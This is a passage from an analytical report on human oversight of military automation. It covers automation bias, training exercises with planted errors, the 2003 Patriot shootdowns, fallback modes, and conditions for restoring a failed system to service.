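These experiments are the best support here for the claim that knowing how a system fails helps people compensate. All the students knew that the aid could fail, but those who had also seen it fail did much better, though only with the kind of failure they had seen. The groups were small and the students were not under fire. The test runs lasted two hours at most, so the experiments don't show whether the effect would last a month. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent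 automation bias. The Berlin results are compatible with that if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two students who had already seen the aid fail still followed its wrong diagnosis.

### When knowing the weakness pays

How much an operator gains also depends on whether they can see a pattern in the errors. For example, software might label 1,000 vehicles, 900 in the open and 100 under trees. It labels 97% of those in the open correctly, but only 55% of those under trees. An analyst working alone labels 85% correctly in both places.

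| Analyst's rule | Correct labels (of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Always follow own judgement | 850 |
| Always follow the software | 928 |
| Use own judgement only under trees | 958 |
| Use own judgement under trees and in any shade (300 more vehicles) | 922 |

An analyst who knows about the trees can avoid 30 of the software's 72 errors. But an analyst who applies this lesson too broadly, overruling the software wherever there is a shadow, does worse than one who always follows the software. If the same 72 errors were scattered at random, no rule based on location would help. A unit's list of failure modes is therefore most useful when the conditions it gives are narrow and easy to recognise.

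### What explanations add

A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that when software explains its outputs, the explanations can make misplaced trust more likely if they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. Many developers hope such explanations will help people spot mistakes, but measures that made people engage critically with the output and verify it independently worked better.

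An explanation could make an analyst more likely to accept a wrong label. If software labels a bus as a missile launcher and adds "long body, several axles", both details are true, and the analyst now has two reasons to agree with the label. A display that shows the unlabelled picture with the question "What could this be other than a launcher?" gives the analyst a reason to look for signs of a bus, such as windows.

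Frequent warnings have a different drawback, which is that people may stop using the system. *Humans and Automation* describes false alarms as a common reason for this, and says they often occur because designers ignored the base rate when they set the alarm threshold. An "AI can make mistakes" message on every output has the same weakness, because it appears beside right and wrong answers alike.

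### A training exercise

A drone unit could build an exercise on these results with 200 recorded clips. The detector is correct in 160, mislabels a vehicle in 20, and misses one in the other 20. Trainers should take the errors from the unit's own failure-mode table where they can. They should also include correct outputs that look wrong at first, such as a "tank" label on a tank that has lost its turret, so that trainees don't learn to reject every surprising output.

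In half of the clips, trainees write down their own answer before the detector's boxes appear. Trainers can then measure algorithm aversion by counting the cases in which the trainee's first answer was wrong, the detector was right, and the trainee kept that first answer. In the other clips, the boxes appear at once, as they would on a mission.

For the first hundred clips, the trainer gives the answer after each decision, shows the raw frame again and names the condition that caused any error. For the second hundred, feedback comes only at the end, to see whether trainees keep checking without reminders. The scores for different errors have to stay separate, as three imaginary trainees show:

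| Trainee | Wrong labels accepted (of 20) | Unmarked vehicles missed (of 20) | Correct outputs rejected (of 160) | Right overall (of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 0 | 160 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 32 | 158 |
| C | 4 | 18 | 4 | 174 |

Trainee A accepted every output and scored slightly higher than B, who caught most of the errors but rejected a fifth of the correct outputs. C scored highest but almost never found a vehicle that the detector had missed. More practice with wrong labels would probably not help C find missed vehicles, since the Berlin students learned to catch only the kind of failure they had practised with.

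Twenty errors of each kind are enough to reveal a serious weakness but not to rank trainees. A trainee who accepts four wrong labels out of 20 might have a true acceptance rate of about 6% to 44%. Errors are also far more common in this exercise than they should be on a mission, so trainees may become too suspicious of the system. A session with only two errors in 100 clips would show whether trainees still check for errors when failures are rare, if the trainers pool many people's results. Trainers should repeat the test with new clips a month later and after each software update. They should plant errors only in recordings and training copies, because another unit might act on an error planted in a live system.

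The armed forces could also use the exercise to fill the gap that the West Point study left. Half of the crews, chosen at random, would practise with failures, and the rest would receive a written warning and practise with a detector that was always right. If each person then saw one wrong label, about 70 people per group would be enough to detect a fall from 20% to 5% four times out of five. Testing each person on several labels would reduce that number.

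### Is a person who only approves a safeguard?

Mikey Dickerson, the founding head of the US Digital Service, argued in Military Times in 2026 that giving a person no job except approving a machine's actions is a design failure, and that the illusion of oversight is worse than having none. He wrote that nobody can concentrate on a job that consists mostly of doing nothing, and that operators in this role eventually lose the skill they would need to supervise.

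His main example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press "P" to proceed. Operators did this dozens or even hundreds of times a day. When software flaws caused overdoses, they pressed the key as usual, in one case several times for the same patient. Three of the six overdose accidents were fatal.

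Operators of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, ignored its alarms and confirmed treatment by reflex, while trusting it to deliver the right dose. This was more than following wrong advice, because they relied too little on the alarms and too much on the dose delivery. Fewer and clearer messages might have helped while keeping the operator involved.

Whether weak oversight is worse than none also depends on whether people take more risk because they think somebody is checking. An approver who catches 20 of 100 errors leaves 80, which is better than having no approver. But a commander who believes that approvers catch most errors may accept a lower confidence threshold. If that doubles the errors to 200, an approver who still catches one in five lets 160 through.

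Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, defend the human role. If security software flags an unarmed person as a threat, for example, an operator who reviews the footage can see that the person has no weapon without knowing why the software was wrong. People also notice things that nobody thought to program, such as a reason to spare a lawful target. Soldiers with good judgement can therefore use systems they don't fully understand, provided they know enough about what those systems do. Wood and Rebera concede that having a person in the loop does not guarantee that the person can intervene.

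This defence is convincing for an operator who looks at the footage, but less so for one who just clicks "approve", or who opens it and takes nothing in. Good judgement also needs feedback. An analyst who never learns whether the people in the videos were fighters has little chance to improve at recognising them, whatever their own character.

Pfaff responds to the problem of fading attention by asking how well people and machines work together in a particular environment, rather than how reliable the software is. He also points out that some outputs cannot be checked against a known answer. A trainer can show that a label was wrong, but not that a prediction of the enemy's intentions was unreasonable, because a plan's success or failure does not prove whether it was good. Exercises can still include planted factual errors, such as a plan that routes a convoy over a bridge that no longer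 exists.

A unit can test whether its approvers are a safeguard by planting errors in outputs that people can check and counting how many the approvers stop. If they approve nearly all the errors, the unit could try retraining them and having them judge the picture before they see the system's label. Until they stop more of the errors, the commander should limit where the system operates and what it may attack as if it acted without approval.

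## Stopping, falling back and returning to service

An operator who suspects a failure has to stop it from doing more harm before anyone knows the cause. The response has seven steps:

| Step | Who needs the authority | What may already be too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop further action on the suspect output | Any operator, without asking first | A missile in flight may have no abort command |
| 2. Tell everyone who uses the output | The operator or watch officer, on a channel that reaches every user | Another headquarters may have acted on its copy |
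| 3. Find earlier outputs with the same fault | A supervisor with access to other units' logs | Aircraft may have struck a wrong target |
| 4. Move to a fallback mode | The commander on duty, from a list agreed beforehand | Threats may get through during the change |
| 5. Keep the records | The operator, who may delay a restart to save them | A restart may have erased the evidence |
| 6. Report the failure | Anyone, directly to the office that warns other units | Another crew may have met the same fault |
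| 7. Restore the system on stated conditions | A commander, with the agreement of someone who did not make the repair | Crews may have gone back to using it unofficially |

The most junior operator needs the authority to stop an action because there may be no time to ask permission. In the *Gettysburg* incident, the strike group took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. An unnecessary stop can do harm, so this authority should cover only the action in doubt. An analyst could hold one strike, for example, without shutting down the whole cell's software.

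Operators cannot stop some actions once they have begun. A Patriot crew can abort an interceptor in flight, but has only seconds to do so. After launching a "fire and forget" missile, a crew may only be able to warn people near the target.

The order of the steps can also change. An air-defence crew has to start its fallback the moment it stops the failed system. If no threat is close, someone should copy the log and photograph the screen before restarting anything.

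### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

In 2003 US Patriot units changed their procedures after shooting down a friendly aircraft, and then shot down another eleven days after the first.

Late on 22 March, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to an air base in Kuwait. One had just begun its descent, at about 18,000 feet, when a Patriot missile hit it and killed both crew members. According to the British inquiry, published in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot battery's display had shown a missile that homes in on radars coming straight at the battery's crew. They sent an IFF challenge, received no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

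The computer's criteria for such missiles covered models from all over the world, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have covered only the weapons Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's encrypted IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power, that triggered no warning in the cockpit. It had passed a check before the engines started, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. Coalition aircraft also used unencrypted codes, but the battery did not have them loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and saw little of the wider air picture.

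These problems extended beyond one battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that encrypted IFF had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also described a third incident, in which the crew of a US aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it.

The Tornado might have been saved if the Patriot crew had waited, because the inquiry thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence said they had about one minute to decide. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had studied Patriot since the late 1970s and helped review the accidents for the Army, put it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years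 of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). The two times may be measured from different moments.

US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The longer British list of causes is more useful to a Patriot crew, who can load missing codes but can't repair an aircraft's transponder. The British also recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and a test challenge to each aircraft after take-off.

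### How a safeguard led to a launch

After the Tornado's loss, commanders apparently wanted a further check before any launch. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), batteries put their launchers on standby but stayed in automatic mode. The system could still classify a track and decide to engage it, but it could not launch a missile until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier from central Iraq. According to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a battery nearer the front detected it too and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The crews and the centre grew more confident as their reports agreed, but Hawley writes that there was no ballistic missile and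 attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

The tactical director at the command centre ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that he meant to prepare for a launch and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker, which was searching for a ballistic missile, detected one of the jets, whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

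Accounts of the order differ. The Washington Post reported that the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command, quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, said the centre violated procedures by ordering the battery "to launch status". That wording fits Hawley's version better. His version is harder to reconcile with the Brookings account, in which an operator approved the system's recommendation to fire without examining it. Both could be true if the approval was the order to make the launchers ready.

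Standby blocked only the last step before a launch and left the broad criteria, the false tracks, the poor communications and the automatic mode in place. It also meant that a routine order to make a launcher ready could now cause it to fire. Before adopting such a measure, a unit should find out which action removes the block and whether everyone who might take that action knows what will happen. A short rehearsal in a simulator could have shown the director what his order would do.

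The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's engagements, then barred the batteries from firing without specific permission for each shot, even in self-defence. Getting that permission often takes too long when a ballistic missile is approaching. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, and that luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

Engineers later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent to each engagement. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley calls it a replacement for standby without the drawback. The operator now decides on a particular track instead of changing a launcher's status. Weapon Safe can't correct a wrong classification, so an operator who trusts the label will still consent to the same mistake.

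### Choosing a fallback

A fallback mode is a simpler or more manual way of doing the task. The four main kinds have different drawbacks and leave different faults in place.

| Fallback | Speed | Staff | Faults it may share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same system, automatic action off | One human decision slower per action | Few extra, but they need time to judge each case | Every error in detection and classification |
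| Narrower use, such as daylight only | Normal within the limits | People to cover everything outside them | Any fault that also occurs within the limits |
| A different sensor or system | Seconds to minutes to redirect it | Another crew and a working link | Shared databases, IFF, power or weather |
| Manual work | Slowest | Often several times as many | Old records, or a faulty camera or radar |

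Switching off automatic action takes an operator only a moment, so it is usually the best way to gain time while staff prepare a fallback that doesn't share the fault. On its own, though, it would be a poor response to a misclassification.

A different system helps only if the crew can get its data. Radar planes and Aegis ships were also watching the sky in 2003, but the Defense Science Board found that the links and software needed to combine their tracks with Patriot's were lacking. It described a Patriot battery as potentially "very much alone". The batteries that agreed about the F/A-18 were able to contact the command centre, but they used the same kind of radar and software as each other.

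Manual work can require more people than a unit has. Suppose an analyst can watch four video feeds with a detector's help but only one without it. If the detector fails, twelve feeds need twelve analysts instead of three. A unit with six analysts has to drop half its feeds, and the commander should decide in advance which ones.

### Taking over from the machine

After the 2003 accidents, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could become vigilant at the right time. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains the panic as a rushed attempt to understand the situation again. An operator who has only been monitoring has to work out where the aircraft are, which are friendly and what the system is about to do. Such operators notice an abnormal situation later and take longer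 to act than people who were already in control.

Hawley does not give this delay in seconds, and the two Tornado figures are estimates of how much time the crew had rather than how much they needed, so a unit has to measure its own takeover time. Trainers can switch off the automation in a simulator without warning and time the crew until they correctly identify every nearby track. If ten drills take 45 seconds on average and the slowest takes 95, planners should allow at least 95 seconds, and a crew with only eight seconds to decide would not be able to take over in time.

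People also lose manual skills they don't use. Hawley points to pilots who rely too heavily on automated flight controls, and Pfaff warns that mental skills may be too hard to regain when a unit needs them. Patriot crews often had little skill to begin with, because becoming competent takes several years of full-time work, according to Armed Forces Journal, and the Army tended to move people to other jobs before then. Simulator sessions help, but trainers find it hard to reproduce the extreme situations in which a person most needs to step in.

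Regular manual shifts are a remedy that reduces output fairly little. If a crew working by hand handles a third of the normal load, doing one shift in ten that way reduces total output by about 7%.

The US Army is rebuilding some of these skills, especially in navigation. The Army's *Traditional Land Navigation Returns to the Basic Leader Course* describes a 2024 class that had to navigate by day and night without GPS. Soldiers still had difficulty using a map and compass, and some could not plot points. Sampson (2026), in *US Army must hone basics of maps, compasses amid tech frenzy*, reported in December that the Army was putting new emphasis on such basics. Seck (2026), in *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*, describes a yearlong study of that question, which will use virtual reality to test people's observation and recall with and without navigation aids.

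The regiment that plays the enemy in U.S. Army exercises probably practises most thoroughly for losing a network. Its soldiers constantly send information over primary, alternate, contingency and emergency networks, so losing one doesn't slow them down. According to Breaking Defense (2026), it would be impractical for every combat brigade to practise this much. Other units train for network loss in particular exercises. The U.S. Army's *Emulating the invisible threat* describes how engineers simulated degraded and denied networks for the 4th Infantry Division in April and May 2026.

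The division later tested its new command platform in the Mojave Desert. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), some soldiers temporarily lost access to parts of it. Others kept maps on whiteboards because they were still learning to use their tablets. In recent testing, monitoring tools automatically quarantined an application while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. Automatic quarantine stops a suspect program quickly, but soldiers who rely on the program need to know immediately that it is unavailable and what to use instead.

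AI can be part of the fallback. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, argues that US forces should expect poor or no connectivity in most future operations, and that AI could help them keep track of targets or make sense of incomplete information. A unit that depends on AI for this needs another fallback in case the AI is wrong while the network is down. Most of the training described here prepares soldiers for a lost signal, which they tend to notice. They have less reason to switch to a paper map when a working screen shows a wrong but believable answer, so exercises should also include this kind of error.

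### Looking back from 13:00

Suppose an analyst discovers at 13:00 that a detector has been mislabelling vehicles since 06:00. It produced 140 outputs in those seven hours, and 35 of them fed later decisions:

| What the output fed | Number | Immediate action | Order of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoys and patrols now moving | 6 | Warn them | 1 |
| Strikes already carried out | 3 | Hold any repeat strike | 2 |
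| Strikes not yet launched | 4 | Hold them | 3 |
| Entries on other units' maps | 12 | Mark them as suspect | 4 |
| Finished camera tasks | 10 | None | 5 |

If the planned strikes are on fixed buildings, a single command can safely suspend them for now. The convoys need the analysts' attention sooner, because halting one on an exposed road may be as dangerous as letting it continue. Nobody can undo the completed strikes, but survivors of a mistaken one may need medical help. These priorities would change if the target of a suspended strike were a missile launcher preparing to fire.

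At six minutes a check, three analysts can review the six movements in 12 minutes and all 35 outputs in 70. The other 105 would take another three and a half hours. The analysts could start with a random sample of 21, which would take 42 minutes. If seven of those are wrong, about 35 of the 105 probably are. Each of the 105 should stay marked as suspect until someone has checked it, because another unit may want to use it tomorrow.

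The fault may also have started before 06:00. If the detector last identified a known vehicle correctly at 04:30, every output since then is suspect. The 140 outputs also don't include anything the detector missed, so someone has to search the raw video of places that people reported clear, starting with the roads ahead of the convoys.

The analysts can review the outputs in this order only if the unit recorded which outputs were used for which decisions. Without that record, they would have to search all 140 outputs for the six urgent ones.

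### When switching off is more dangerous

Commanders may object that they can't stop using a system during a war. After the Tornado's loss, US officials refused to suspend air operations, and Major General Daniel Leaf said, "We cannot afford a pause," according to PBS (2003). The objection is reasonable if switching to the fallback would cause more deaths than the fault would.

Patriot's record in 2003 allows a rough comparison between leaving the system on and switching it off. The two shootdowns killed three airmen. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas under Patriot's protection. Patriots engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. Switching Patriot off might have saved the three airmen, but that gain would have been outweighed if all nine missiles had got through and killed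 more than three people between them. A single Scud killed 28 soldiers at Dhahran, so switching Patriot off for the whole war would probably have led to more deaths.

The case for automatic fire is weaker than the case for Patriot as a whole. Suppose requiring an operator's consent would have let one of the nine missiles through but saved all three airmen. Automatic fire would have been the better choice only if that missile would have killed more than three people.

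When a crew only suspects a fault, it can compare the expected deaths per day:

- If the system keeps running: the chance that the fault is real × fatal errors per day if it is × deaths per error.
- If the crew falls back: threats per day × the extra share that gets through × deaths per threat, plus any deaths from the fallback's own errors.

In a hypothetical example, two attack drones approach a base each day. Automatic guns stop 90% of them and manual guns stop 60%, and each drone that gets through kills one person on average. Falling back to manual guns therefore adds 2 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.6 deaths a day. The suspected fault, if real, would make the automatic guns shoot down a friendly helicopter with four people aboard once every five days, or 0.8 deaths a day. If manual crews would not make that mistake, falling back is better when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 75%.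 Blocking automatic fire along the helicopters' route might be better than either choice.

Nobody can work this out while a drone is approaching, and the inputs are guesses. Staff can work it out beforehand for the likely faults and write the result into the unit's orders. They should work it out again whenever the threat changes.

### Reporting the failure and restoring the system

Other crews need a warning long before investigators finish. The two Patriot shootdowns were eleven days apart, but Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. A first report should go out within the hour, even if the cause is still unknown, and give the time, the software version, the conditions, the wrong output and what the crew is doing instead.

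Fear of punishment may delay such reports. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair because the board was using hindsight to judge a man who had done what he was trained to do. Central Command eventually announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Army's attempt to correct Patriot's faults shows why crew performance should be one of the conditions for restoring a system. Hawley took part in the operational test of Post-Deployment Build 6, new software meant to fix many of the problems from 2003. Crews in the test still shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often. Army evaluators concluded that the software demanded more of operators than the training standard provided. Yet Hawley writes that the request to release it mostly did not address these problems and contained the usual assurances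 that all was well. He had argued for better training for years, so he is not a neutral witness, but the evaluators' conclusion supports him. In 2017 he wrote that similar incidents still occurred in tests of later upgrades.

A commander could require the following before a system returns to full use:

- Engineers have found the cause, and the repaired system handles both the saved cases it got wrong and new ones like them.
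- Crews have passed an exercise in which the same failure occurs without warning.
- The system has run beside the fallback for an agreed period, with nobody acting on its outputs alone.
- The order restoring it states which result would take it out of service again.

If engineers can't find the cause, the commander can still allow a narrower use that the fault is unlikely to affect.

When a fault comes and goes, a period without failures after a repair is weak evidence that the repair worked. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF failed five times in five hours. If failures come at random at that rate, 37% of resets that repair nothing will still be followed by an hour without a failure, and about 5% by three hours without one. The 3/*n* bound uses the same reasoning. For a fault that appears once a month, the unit would have to wait three months without a failure to have the same evidence. If it can't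 wait that long, engineers need to find a way to trigger the fault on purpose and show that the repaired system no longer fails.
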